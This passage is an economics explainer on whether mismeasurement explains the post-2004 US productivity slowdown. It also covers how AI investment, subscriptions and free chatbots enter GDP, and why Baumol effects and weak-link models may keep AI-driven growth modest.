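For computers, they found that the error had grown. The official price index for computers and related equipment fell by 19 percent a year in 1995–2004, while their alternative fell by 27 percent. In 2004–2014 the official index fell by 7 percent a year and the alternative by 19 percent, so the gap widened from 8 percentage points to 12.

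But by 2014 the United States had largely stopped making computers. Computer and communications equipment fell from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014. An imported computer adds to investment and is then subtracted as an import, so an error in its price mostly cancels out of GDP. As a rough check, an 8-point error on 2.9 percent of output lowers measured growth by 0.23 points, while a 12-point error on 0.5 percent lowers it by 0.06. The detailed calculation puts the effect at 0.27 points before 2004 and 0.13 after.

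Byrne and colleagues then added less certain corrections for software, specialised equipment, intangible investment, internet quality, online shopping, globalisation and fracking.

| Growth in business output per hour (points a year) | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Correction for IT equipment and software | +0.38 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
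| Correction for intangible investment | +0.11 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Other corrections | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Corrected figures | 3.65 | 1.72 | 1.93 |

The corrections raise growth in both periods, but more during the boom, so the slowdown becomes slightly larger. Only the "other" row supports the mismeasurement explanation. Part of it comes from the years when American firms were moving production to China. Statisticians missed much of the saving on imports and so overstated GDP growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

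The corrections change TFP growth even less. If firms bought more computing power than the accounts show, both output and the capital used to produce it grew faster than measured, and the two errors largely cancel.

Some of these corrections rest on judgement. Researchers had studied computer prices closely but had much less evidence on software and specialised equipment, which had grown to 68 percent of IT investment. Byrne and colleagues therefore tried an extreme case, in which software prices after 2004 fell 5 percentage points a year faster than the official index. This assumption added only about 0.1 percentage points to labour productivity growth.

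Health care is a more serious gap. The economist Martin Baily had expected measurement error to explain a good part of the slowdown. The paper changed his mind, but he still objected that statisticians make little effort to record better diagnosis and surgery. If medicine improved faster after 2004 than before, these tests would not show it. But growth also slowed in manufacturing, retail, wholesale and utilities, where output is relatively easy to measure. An error confined to hospitals or websites cannot explain a slowdown in about two thirds of industries.

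### Whether free services could be worth $2.7 trillion

Syverson asked whether the uncounted benefits could plausibly be as large as the missing output. He needed to count only the consumer surplus added after 2004, since people already enjoyed plenty of it before. Most of the products thought to provide these benefits need an internet connection, so he used estimates of what people gain from having one.

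Four studies based on what households pay for broadband, updated to 2015, imply a surplus of $17 billion to $132 billion a year. Even the highest estimate is less than 5 percent of the missing output.

A fifth method produces a much larger figure by counting time as well as money. People pay little for Facebook or YouTube but spend many hours on them, and they could have spent those hours on something else. Syverson's version has four steps:

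1. The average American has 10.8 hours a day free of work, sleep and personal care. At an after-tax wage of $21.90, that time is worth about $86,300 a year.
2. Adding disposable income of $42,100 gives a "full income" of $128,400.
3. Earlier research put the surplus from the internet at up to 3 percent of full income, or about $3,850 per person.
4. Multiplying by the number of people with broadband at home, and subtracting the same calculation for 2004, gives a gain of $842 billion a year.

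This is still less than a third of $2.7 trillion, even though Syverson chose generous assumptions. Valuing every free hour at the average wage, including the free hours of children and retired people, almost certainly overstates what that time is worth. Baily objected more fundamentally to measuring an industry's output by the time people spend using its products, since nobody measures the car industry's output by the hours people spend driving.

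Gordon converts the $842 billion into about 0.6 percentage points of annual growth, out of a slowdown of 1.8 points. Byrne and colleagues prefer an estimate of 0.3 points, but Gordon considers that too dismissive. Byrne and colleagues also argue that none of this value belongs in business productivity. They compare an evening on social media to a family playing in the park with a football they bought. The family combines a market product with its own time, and GDP includes the ball but not the enjoyment.

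Byrne and colleagues find that counting free services at the value of the advertising that pays for them would add less than 0.01 percentage points a year to growth. Advertising of every kind is only about 1.3 percent of business output, and online advertising mostly replaced advertising in newspapers and on television.

### Three further checks

If the missing growth was in digital products, the industries that make and deliver them must have grown far faster than recorded. Syverson examined a broad group that includes computer makers, software publishers, telecommunications, film and broadcasting. Its real output rose by 64 percent between 2004 and 2015. To account for the missing $2.7 trillion as well, its output would have had to grow almost fivefold, and its output per worker would have had to rise by 363 percent. During the boom, productivity in durable goods manufacturing rose by 83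 percent, the most of any major sector. The group made up only 7.7 percent of GDP in 2004, and the missing output amounts to about twice that share of the economy.

Syverson also compared countries. If the slowdown were a measurement error caused by digital technology, it should look largest in the countries that use or produce the most of that technology. He found no such pattern. A country where 20 percentage points more households had broadband had a slowdown only 0.02 points larger, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. The share of the economy that produces digital technology did not predict the size of the slowdown either.

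This comparison is less decisive than the arithmetic about industries. With only about 25 countries, it could miss a moderate effect, especially on the production side, where the margins of error are wide. It also would not detect the error if people everywhere gained about equally from the same free services, because official figures would then be wrong by about the same amount in every country.

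His remaining check uses national income. In principle, GDP equals the income people earn from producing it. If companies paid staff to build products that they then gave away, recorded incomes might exceed recorded spending. After 2004 they did, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP. But the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and it coincided with unusually high profits and a falling share of income going to employees. If firms were paying people to make things they did not sell, one would expect the opposite.

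### Growth that disappears when products are replaced

The strongest evidence of a large error comes from *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018) and has little to do with the internet. The paper examines what happens when a better rival replaces a product in the shops. Statisticians can no longer find the old product's price, so they usually assume that it changed in line with the prices of products that survived. But quality is often improving fastest among the products that rivals replace.

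In their example, 80 percent of products do not improve, and their prices rise by 4 percent. Existing makers improve another 10 percent, whose prices fall by 6 percent after adjusting for quality. Rivals replace the last 10 percent with better versions, and quality-adjusted prices there also fall by 6 percent. True inflation is 2 percent. Statisticians leave out the products that rivals replaced and average the rest, which gives 2.9 percent. If spending grows by 4 percent, real growth is 2 percent, but statisticians report only 1.1 percent.

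Nobody can observe this error directly, so Aghion and colleagues infer it from market shares. If new businesses offer better value than the figures show, customers should move to them and the surviving businesses should lose ground:

missing growth ≈ annual percentage fall in survivors' market share ÷ (σ − 1)

The elasticity σ measures how readily customers switch between sellers. If they switch easily, a small improvement wins many of them, so a given loss of share by surviving sellers implies less missing growth. In retail, survivors' share fell by about 2.7 percent a year and σ was 3.22. Dividing 2.7 by σ − 1, or 2.22, gives about 1.2 points of missing growth a year. The researchers had no sales data for most industries, so they used each establishment's share of employment five years after it opened.

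| Period | Measured growth (percent a year) | Missing growth (points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1995 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 2.32 |
| 1996–2005 | 2.68 | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| 2006–2013 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.63 |

Measured growth here is TFP growth, expressed as the equivalent gain in labour efficiency. Over the whole period, the official figures miss more than a fifth of true growth. Very little of the missing growth comes from manufacturing. Most comes from shops, hotels and restaurants, probably because national chains opened new branches.

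Missing growth rose by 0.17 points after 2005, while measured growth fell by 1.70, so the rise explains a tenth of the slowdown. When Aghion and colleagues used payroll instead of employment, missing growth rose by 0.42 points, which would explain a quarter. When they counted new establishments from their first year instead of waiting five years, missing growth fell. They conclude in the published version that their results do not explain the slowdown, and none of their variations comes close to doing so.

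Adding the largest estimates, 0.42 points for replaced products and Gordon's 0.6 for free services, gives about 1 point out of a slowdown of roughly 1.8, though the estimates overlap and measure slightly different things. Even if both are right, and leisure is counted as if it were business output, over 40 percent of the slowdown would still be real.

### Paying people to give up free services

Hours online are a crude measure of value, because an hour of idle scrolling counts as much as an hour of talking to a distant relative. In a 2019 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure the value more directly with choice experiments. They offered each participant a randomly chosen sum of money to give up a service, such as Facebook, for a month. To encourage honest answers, they carried out the deal for a few participants, who were paid only if they stayed off the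 service.

If half the participants accept $40 to give up the service for a month and half refuse, the median user values it at about $40 a month. The share who refuse at each price gives a demand curve for a free service, and the area under the curve is the consumer surplus. For Facebook, the median valuation was about $48 a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

These are large amounts for a free website, but they add little to growth. If 200 million Americans each valued Facebook at $40 a month, the total would be $96 billion a year, or about half a percent of GDP in 2017. Spread over the 13 years since Facebook started in 2004, that is about 0.04 percentage points of growth a year. Brynjolfsson and several co-authors later proposed a measure called GDP-B (B for benefits), which adds changes in consumer surplus to GDP. They estimated that including Facebook would raise annual growth by 0.05 to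 0.11 points. Even at the upper figure, it would take about 16 new services as valuable as Facebook to offset a slowdown of 1.8 points.

People value some services far more. The median participant wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. But Americans were already using search engines, email and online maps during the boom, so counting them would raise growth before 2004 as well as after. A service adds to growth in GDP-B only while its value is rising. Facebook's estimated value per user fell between 2016 and 2017. The difference could be chance, but if it was real, Facebook may have lowered growth that year.

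The experiments probably overstate the value of social media in particular. People tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Someone who quits Facebook while their friends stay loses touch with them, but if everybody quit, they would find other ways to keep in contact. A fair comparison over time would also need similar experiments for older inventions. Free television reached nearly every American home between 1950 and 1955, and Gordon thinks valuing it by the hours people watched would add an especially large surplus to those years.

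### What later evidence adds

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Can potential mismeasurement of the digital economy explain the post‑crisis slowdown*, an OECD working paper, concluded that the errors were too small to account for the slowdown but could grow as more transactions become digital. In 2025 John Fernald, Robert Inklaar and Dimitrije Ruzic attributed the slowdown in the United States and large European countries mainly to weaker TFP growth, a finding that held after they allowed for intangible assets and data revisions. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, still treats the slowdown as a fact.

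The case against mismeasurement as the cause of the slowdown is therefore strong for the digital products that people suspected at the time, and weaker for health care and other services whose quality statisticians hardly try to measure. It also applies only to the slowdown, because official figures probably missed at least half a percentage point of growth a year both before and after 2004. They are an incomplete measure of progress whether or not growth has slowed.

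Jason Furman, in the discussion of Byrne and colleagues' paper, argued that a real slowdown, rather than a measurement error, was a reason for optimism about later figures. Statisticians' methods change slowly, so weak growth caused by bad measurement would probably have continued. True productivity growth varies much more and could recover.

The Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast of labour productivity growth from 1.8 to 1.5 percent a year in 2017, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Productivity has grown faster than either forecast since 2019, so the preceding decade of slow growth, though mostly real, was a poor predictor of later growth.

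## How AI enters GDP and what the accounts miss

Official statistics missed some of the value of digital products before and after 2004, and they miss some of the value of AI in much the same way. But AI has also brought a huge rise in investment, which GDP counts. According to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), American companies now spend about $840 billion a year on data centres, computers and communications equipment, or about 2.5 percent of GDP. Even so, the boom has added little to American output so far, mainly because most of the equipment is imported.

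### One dollar in four cases

How much a dollar of AI spending adds to GDP depends on what it pays for.

| What the dollar pays for | How statisticians record it | Added to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Imported chips and servers | $1 of investment, $1 of imports | Nothing |
| Building a data centre in the United States | $1 of investment, about 10 cents of imports | About 90 cents |
| A firm's AI subscription | A running cost of the firm | Nothing, unless it leads to more output |
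| Answering questions on a free chatbot | A cost to the AI company, with no sale | Nothing |

Statisticians subtract imports because the figures for investment and consumption already include them, and GDP covers only domestic production. Importing a server therefore leaves GDP unchanged. Strictly, an imported chip may add a few cents, because the profits of American chip designers belong in American GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, while factories in Asia make most of them. Official figures may not record all of the designers' profits as exports.

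Data centre construction is mostly domestic. Furman assumes that imports make up about 10 percent of spending on the buildings, compared with 90 percent for computers and 80 percent for communications equipment. But the buildings cost much less than the computers inside them.

An AI subscription that a firm buys is an intermediate input, meaning something used up in making another product. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software designer who pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, because the program's price already includes the cost of the AI. The AI company accounts for $25 of that and the designer for $75. If the designer would have sold the same program for $100 without AI, GDP is unchanged and $25 of it shifts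 from the designer to the AI company. GDP rises if the designer writes more programs, or if the labour that AI saves produces something elsewhere.

The way a firm obtains AI also affects how statisticians count it. If a telephone company buys a customer-service program with AI built in for $100, or develops one of the same value in-house, statisticians count the program as investment and GDP rises by $100. If the company stops buying software and rents AI by the month instead, they count the fees as a running cost rather than investment, though the AI company's spending on developing its model still counts as investment.

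When a chatbot is free, there is no sale to record. If the AI company spends a dollar on electricity to answer questions, the power company's output rises by a dollar and the AI company's value added falls by a dollar. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that OpenAI had about 15.5 million paying subscribers and 400 million weekly users in May 2025, so about 4 percent of users were paying for a standard subscription.

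AI services add to GDP when they go to final users. Carpinelli and colleagues give as examples a personal ChatGPT subscription (consumption), cloud computing that OpenAI uses to train a new model (investment), cloud services for the armed forces (government spending) and a foreign firm's use of an American data centre (exports).

### Why the investment boom added so little

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen estimate how much the AI boom contributes to GDP growth each quarter. They add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. In the last quarter of 2025, the investment added about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth, but net imports subtracted 0.61 points, leaving 0.14, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

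The balance varies a lot between quarters. In the first quarter of 2026, the buildout contributed 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 points for imports. The estimates are also rough because the national accounts have no separate line for AI, and the categories used instead include ordinary software, office computers and power lines that serve other customers. Soto and colleagues leave out communications equipment, which includes data centre networks but also mobile phones. Epoch AI, a research group, separately estimates spending on data centre networks.

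More recent figures show the same offset. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software and imports of computers and semiconductors had roughly equal and opposite effects on growth, according to economist Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis had revised both figures up in its second estimate. Chinn's earlier post, *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), found that the two had mostly cancelled out before then too, except in the second quarter of 2026.

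Contributions of this kind do not show how large the economy would have been without the boom. For example, builders who work on data centres might otherwise have built offices. In November 2026 Furman tried to estimate this with FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff have used since 1996. He compared the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

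By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP in domestic production. In the model, the total effect on GDP is also about 0.3 percent. Workers and firms that earned more from the boom also spent more, but in the model this extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to set higher interest rates, which hold back housing and other investment. Private investment outside the boom has in fact fallen, from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, though the simulated effect need not explain all of that fall.

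The boom has also raised share prices, which makes shareholders richer and encourages them to spend more. Including these gains doubles the effect to 0.6 percent of GDP. That is about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year since the boom began in mid-2024. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

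Other evidence suggests a larger effect from wealth. Econbrowser cites research by Bigot and Espic, who attribute about half of the 2 percent growth in consumption in 2025 to rising household wealth, of which AI shares are only a part. Furman's *What If?* cautions in its simulation notes that FRB/US tends to show small responses and handles the financial system poorly. However, trade data suggest that the true import share could be above 75 percent, which would make the effect of the spending even smaller.

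Furman's simulation excludes any productivity gains from using AI, so it can't be used to estimate their size. It does show that a country can spend heavily on a new technology without growing much faster, leaving aside whether the technology works.

Imported chips can lower measured TFP for a time, because buying them adds to the capital stock but not to GDP. If new chips cost 1 percent of GDP and statisticians put their annual rent at 30 percent of their price, measured TFP growth falls by 0.3 percentage points unless the chips raise output by 0.3 percent.

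Data centres should contribute more to GDP once they are running. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building. At quoted prices it rents for $6.6 to $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million to run, so it would pay for itself within a year. They infer that annual sales of AI services could soon add as much to GDP as the investment did. This inference assumes that customers pay the quoted prices and use the chips all the time, and that most of the services go to final users. They consider the last assumption reasonable because firms outside the AI industry still use little AI, but they know of no data on it.

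### The claim that AI made up 92 percent of growth

In September 2025, Furman also calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of that year. Excluding that investment, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. Many commentators took this to mean that AI was saving the economy from stagnation, but Furman disagreed. AI Data Analytics Network's *Data center investment drives US economy growth* quotes his caveat that it was "probably not the case" that growth would have been almost zero without the buildout.

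The 92 percent figure is higher than the later figures mainly because it does not subtract imports. GDP grew at an average annual rate of about 1.6 percent in the first half of 2025, so 92 percent of that growth is about 1.5 percentage points. Carpinelli and colleagues find that after subtracting imports, technology investment contributed almost 0.3 points in the first quarter and 0.6 in the second. The average of 0.45 points is about 28 percent of growth. Over the first three quarters of 2025, they put the share at about 20 percent.

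The 92 percent also includes ordinary software and office computers, much of which firms would have bought without AI. Shares of growth can be misleading when growth is low, because the positive contributions can add up to far more than 100 percent. Calculated the same way, consumer spending accounted for about two thirds of growth in the first half of 2025. Consumer spending and technology investment together made up nearly 160 percent of growth, and declines in other components offset the excess.

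Revisions to GDP growth cause a similar problem. A contribution of 0.14 points in the last quarter of 2025 would be a tenth of the growth in the first official estimate (1.4 percent) but more than two thirds of that in the latest (0.2 percent).

Analysts have since published many other estimates of AI's share of GDP growth. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, while economists at the St. Louis Fed attributed 39 percent of growth in the third quarter of that year to AI-related investment, according to Gizmodo. The ING economist Knightley calculates that technology investment accounted for 50.2 percent of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports.

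The estimate changes again if we count what the technology industries produce instead of what firms invest. Carpinelli and colleagues find that computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design contributed about 40 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. This method includes sales of services as well as new equipment, but most of what these industries sell has little to do with AI.

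### Measuring the output of AI itself

All of these figures measure spending or sales. If AI is getting cheaper, the amount of AI that people use could be growing much faster than the amount they pay for it. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, try to estimate this for the United States in four steps:

1. Start with the electricity that AI data centres use. From the power needs of each type of chip, work out how many hours the chips ran.
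2. Multiply those hours by the market rent for each type of chip. This puts spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.
3. Assume that half of the computing answers users' requests and the other half goes to training and research.
4. Adjust each half for falling prices. The price of using a model of a given ability falls by about 94 percent a year, and the computing needed to train one falls by about two thirds.

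The 94 percent figure comes from a marketplace where many companies sell access to their models. Korinek and McKelvey group the models by benchmark score and track the cheapest in each group. The price of a given amount of text fell by about 97 percent a year, but answers became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the cost of an answer fell less.

Spending on AI computing rose by 142 percent in 2025. After adjusting for quality, AI production rose by 2,271 percent, or almost 24-fold.

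Korinek and McKelvey then calculate what they call AI GDP by imagining that all AI activity takes place on an island that trades with the rest of the economy. They value the island's services at 1.5 times the cost of the computing, add the value of training new models, and subtract electricity and labour, which the island imports. This gives about $250 billion in 2025, roughly the annual revenue of American passenger airlines. In real terms, AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

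Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) reports a similar fall in prices, estimating that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold, or 92 percent, a year. Both estimates depend on benchmark scores, so their agreement does not show that users gain as much as the scores suggest.

Official price indexes for fast-moving technologies rarely fall by more than 20 to 30 percent a year. Spending on AI GDP rose by about 145 percent in 2025. With a price index that fell by 25 percent, measured real output would have grown about 3.3-fold, instead of more than 27-fold.

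The spending estimates are uncertain too. The equal split between training and use relies on anecdotal evidence, and little is known about AI companies' profit margins. But even large errors in these estimates would matter less than the choice of price index.

### How much the index formula matters

We can't safely add AI's growth of 2,600 percent to GDP and conclude that the official figures miss a boom. Suppose AI makes up 0.8 percent of GDP in two successive years while its real output rises 27-fold and nothing else changes. Since people spend the same share of their money on AI, its price must have fallen to about a twenty-seventh of what it was.

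| Method | Calculation | Growth in real GDP (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year prices | 0.992 + 0.008 × 27 | 20.8 |
| Second-year prices | 1 ÷ (0.992 + 0.008 ÷ 27) | 0.8 |
| Fisher index | √(1.208 × 1.0078) | 10.3 |
| Logarithmic index with average shares | 27^0.008 | 2.7 |

Measuring growth at first-year prices values every unit of AI as highly as when AI was scarce and expensive, while measuring it at second-year prices gives each unit very little weight. The Fisher index, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses, is the geometric mean of the two measures. The logarithmic index weights each product's logarithmic growth by its average share of spending.

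The choice of method matters here because the change is so large. If AI output had risen by only 10 percent, every method would give growth of 0.07 or 0.08 percent. The methods also disagree less when growth is calculated over shorter periods. If the same 27-fold rise were spread evenly over four quarters, and statisticians multiplied together the Fisher indexes for each quarter, annual growth would be about 3.0 percent instead of 10.3.

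The result also depends on AI's share of GDP in the first year. AI GDP was about $102 billion in 2024, or roughly 0.35 percent of GDP. If the share rises from there to 0.8 percent, the annual Fisher index gives growth of about 5 percent. Korinek and McKelvey report a similar upper bound of 4 percentage points for 2025 and 2 points for 2024, if all the improvement in AI passed directly into final output.

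Very little of the increase in how much AI a dollar buys shows up in real GDP, because firms use much of the AI as an intermediate input. If a software designer's $25 now buys 27 times as much AI as a year ago, a better price index would raise the AI company's real output and the designer's real inputs by the same amount. Real GDP depends on the finished program, so it would not change. The accounts would only attribute more of the growth to the AI company and less to the designer.

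Statisticians count AI training as investment, as they do other research and development. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that training output rose almost ninefold in 2025, while spending on it rose 2.4-fold. That spending averaged about 0.25 percent of GDP over 2024 and 2025. If the official price index showed no fall, replacing it with theirs would add about 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025, using the logarithmic formula. This is probably an overestimate, because a model trained with nine times as much effective computing is unlikely to be worth nine times as much.

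The same doubt applies to benchmark scores. The Conversable Economist blog points out that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to a point and much less beyond it. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email gains little when the model learns to solve harder mathematics problems. Korinek and McKelvey accept this and do not claim that errors in measuring AI change the headline figures much yet, but they think the errors could matter more if AI begins to replace labour on a large scale.

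### What free chatbots are worth

Free chatbots are final consumption, so better statistics on them could increase measured GDP. Coyle and Poquiz describe three ways to value them: what they cost to provide, what people pay for similar services, and how much people say, or show in experiments, they would need to be paid to give them up.

By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, all the computing used to answer users' requests in 2025 was worth about $110 billion, or roughly a third of a percent of GDP. That total includes paid and business use, so valuing free household use at its cost would add less than that to GDP.

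Using the price of a paid service gives an estimate of a similar order of magnitude. If 150 million Americans used a free chatbot and each valued it at $20 a month, a common subscription price, the total would be $36 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of GDP. But the subscription price is a poor guide to the value of the free version, because someone who declines to subscribe values the extra features at less than $20 a month but may value the free version at much more or much less than that.

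Experiments could measure consumer surplus more directly, as they did for Facebook, which the median user valued at about $40 a month. If those 150 million people valued chatbots as highly, the total would be $72 billion a year, or about 0.2 percent of GDP. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. For free chatbots to have added a full percentage point a year, each user would have to value them at about $750 a month. The number of users and the values they place on chatbots are invented, but they show how large the surplus would have to be to add much to growth.

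Even a reliable estimate of the surplus from free chatbots would be hard to add to GDP fairly. Chatbots partly replace search engines, which were also free and highly valued, so only the improvement over search is a gain. Other products create surplus too, so adding it for AI alone would exaggerate AI's importance. Governments and central banks also use GDP to judge tax revenue, employment and inflation, and the surplus from a free chatbot generates no tax revenue or jobs.

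GDP also leaves out harms from AI. Brookings' *Counting AI* lists greater exposure to cyberattacks, loss of privacy, and the harm to writers and artists whose work AI companies use without payment. An account that added AI's uncounted benefits but ignored these harms would still be incomplete.

Some countries publish estimates of the value of unpaid housework separately from GDP, but AI could make these less accurate. Statisticians usually value housework by the hours people spend on it. If an AI assistant halves the time a family spends planning meals and filling in forms, the recorded value of that work also halves, even though the family is better off.

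### Separate accounts for AI

Statistical offices are trying to make AI easier to see without changing GDP itself. They use satellite (or thematic) accounts, which gather one kind of activity from across the economy and measure it by the usual rules. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has such accounts for the marine economy, which was 1.8 percent of GDP in 2022, and for the digital economy, which was 10 percent.

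Highfill and colleagues at the Bureau of Economic Analysis describe three steps for building a satellite account. Statisticians choose the relevant products, estimate how much of each belongs to the subject, then work out which industries produce it and how many people they employ. The second step is the hardest for AI because the Bureau's tables have no product category for it, even though they are detailed enough to distinguish three types of blade for powered circular saws. Trade data on chips and surveys of research spending can help fill the gap, but neither was designed for this purpose.

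In June 2026 the Bureau's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year, covering data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use, among other things (Arora, 2026). Britain is at an earlier stage. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, lists products to include in such an account. It also warns that when a multinational develops AI in one country and runs it in another, it can be hard to decide which country's accounts should include it.

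The international rules for national accounts changed in 2025 to treat data as an asset and AI as a separate type of software. This will help statisticians track investment in AI, but it will not show how firms use it. Coyle and Poquiz compare the problem to measuring the effects of steam power. Tables of inputs and outputs would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not that production had moved from homes into factories.

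Brookings proposes an index of how much AI each industry uses, which could appear within weeks instead of years. AI companies already count the text their models process, and they could report anonymous totals by industry and region. Brookings suggests that if an industry's productivity jumps just as its AI use rises, AI is probably the cause. That inference is hasty, because industries that adopt AI early often had fast productivity growth already. But the index would measure how intensively firms use AI, which most surveys do not.

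## Why very capable AI may still produce modest growth

Better price indexes and faster surveys would record more of what AI does, but measured economic growth might still be 3 or 4 percent a year. Economists give two related reasons, both of which apply even if AI becomes extraordinarily capable. People spend a growing share of their money on the goods and services that technology improves least, and production requires every essential task to be done, including those AI cannot do.

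### Baumol's mechanism

The economist William Baumol described the first reason in the 1960s while studying the performing arts. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet today as they did in the 1820s. Their pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If audiences keep coming, concerts take a larger share of spending, even though musicians are no more productive.

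In an imaginary economy, half the workers make goods and half provide care, and people always want the two in equal amounts. Productivity in goods doubles three times, while productivity in care never changes.

| Productivity in goods | Share of workers making goods | Total output | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | – |
| 2 | 33% | 133 | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 160 | 20% |
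| 8 | 11% | 178 | 11% |

Each doubling of productivity in the goods industry adds less to total output than the one before, because goods have become a smaller part of the economy. However productive the industry becomes, total output can never exceed 200. Farming has also become a smaller part of the economy. It employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now, so even a much better harvester would barely affect GDP.

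### Weak links and the elasticity of substitution

Weak-link models apply the same reasoning to the tasks within production. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats output as the result of many essential tasks. Even with unlimited amounts of some tasks, output stays finite because the scarcest tasks limit it.

How tightly they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one thing can replace another. If human work becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to machine work, and firms respond by using 5 percent more machine work for each hour of human work, the elasticity is about 0.5. An elasticity of zero means the two are used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When the elasticity is below one, a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, as goods did in the table.

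Suppose AI makes tasks worth 30 percent of all costs free, and the workers who did them move to the remaining tasks. The remaining 70 percent of tasks now get all the workers, so 43 percent more of each gets done (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). If production needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output gets a one-time increase of 43 percent. Spread over ten years, that is 3.6 percent a year on top of ordinary growth.

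With an elasticity of 0.5, firms can also use the free tasks lavishly to make up for some of the scarce ones. A builder with unlimited free plans, cost estimates and safety checks gets more done in a day, for example. This adds another 43 percent, so output roughly doubles (1.43 × 1.43 = 2.04), or grows by an extra 7.4 percent a year for ten years. In general, where *s* is the share of costs that becomes free and σ is the elasticity:

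new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

| Elasticity | Rise in output when 30 percent of costs become free | Extra growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 43% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 104% | 7.4% |
| 0.75 | 316% | 15.3% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Much of the argument therefore depends on the choice of elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and cite research that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5. Such estimates come from economies where technology changed gradually. People may find more ways to do without a scarce task when they have longer to redesign their work, as manufacturers did once they had electric motors.

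The example also depends on displaced workers finding other work. If they did not, output would not rise at all when production uses inputs in fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti calculate that GDP would rise by only 18 percent if half of all labour, roughly the part that someone could do remotely on a computer, became infinitely productive. But their calculation holds the amount of labour in the remaining jobs constant. If the displaced half moved into those jobs and used only the existing equipment, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent.

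Weak links limit how much output can rise, but not how fast it rises. If firms achieved the 43 percent gain in three years instead of ten, output would grow by an extra 12.6 percent a year over those three years. An economy with severe bottlenecks could therefore briefly grow at double-digit rates if adoption were fast enough.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Over longer periods, growth also depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. To estimate this from history, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different decades. Combining the results with official data, they infer that machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

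If that pattern continues, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with constant growth. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. It eventually accelerates without limit, unless some tasks always need people. American output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, which is much closer to the first simulation.

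Both forecasts rely on a weak estimate of past automation. If automation ran at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

In the slower simulation, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually perform every task or never perform the last 3 percent. Bloom (2026), in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, likewise expects that for many years it will be hard to tell an economy heading for explosive growth from one held back by bottlenecks.

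### Moll and Imas's case for 4 to 5 percent

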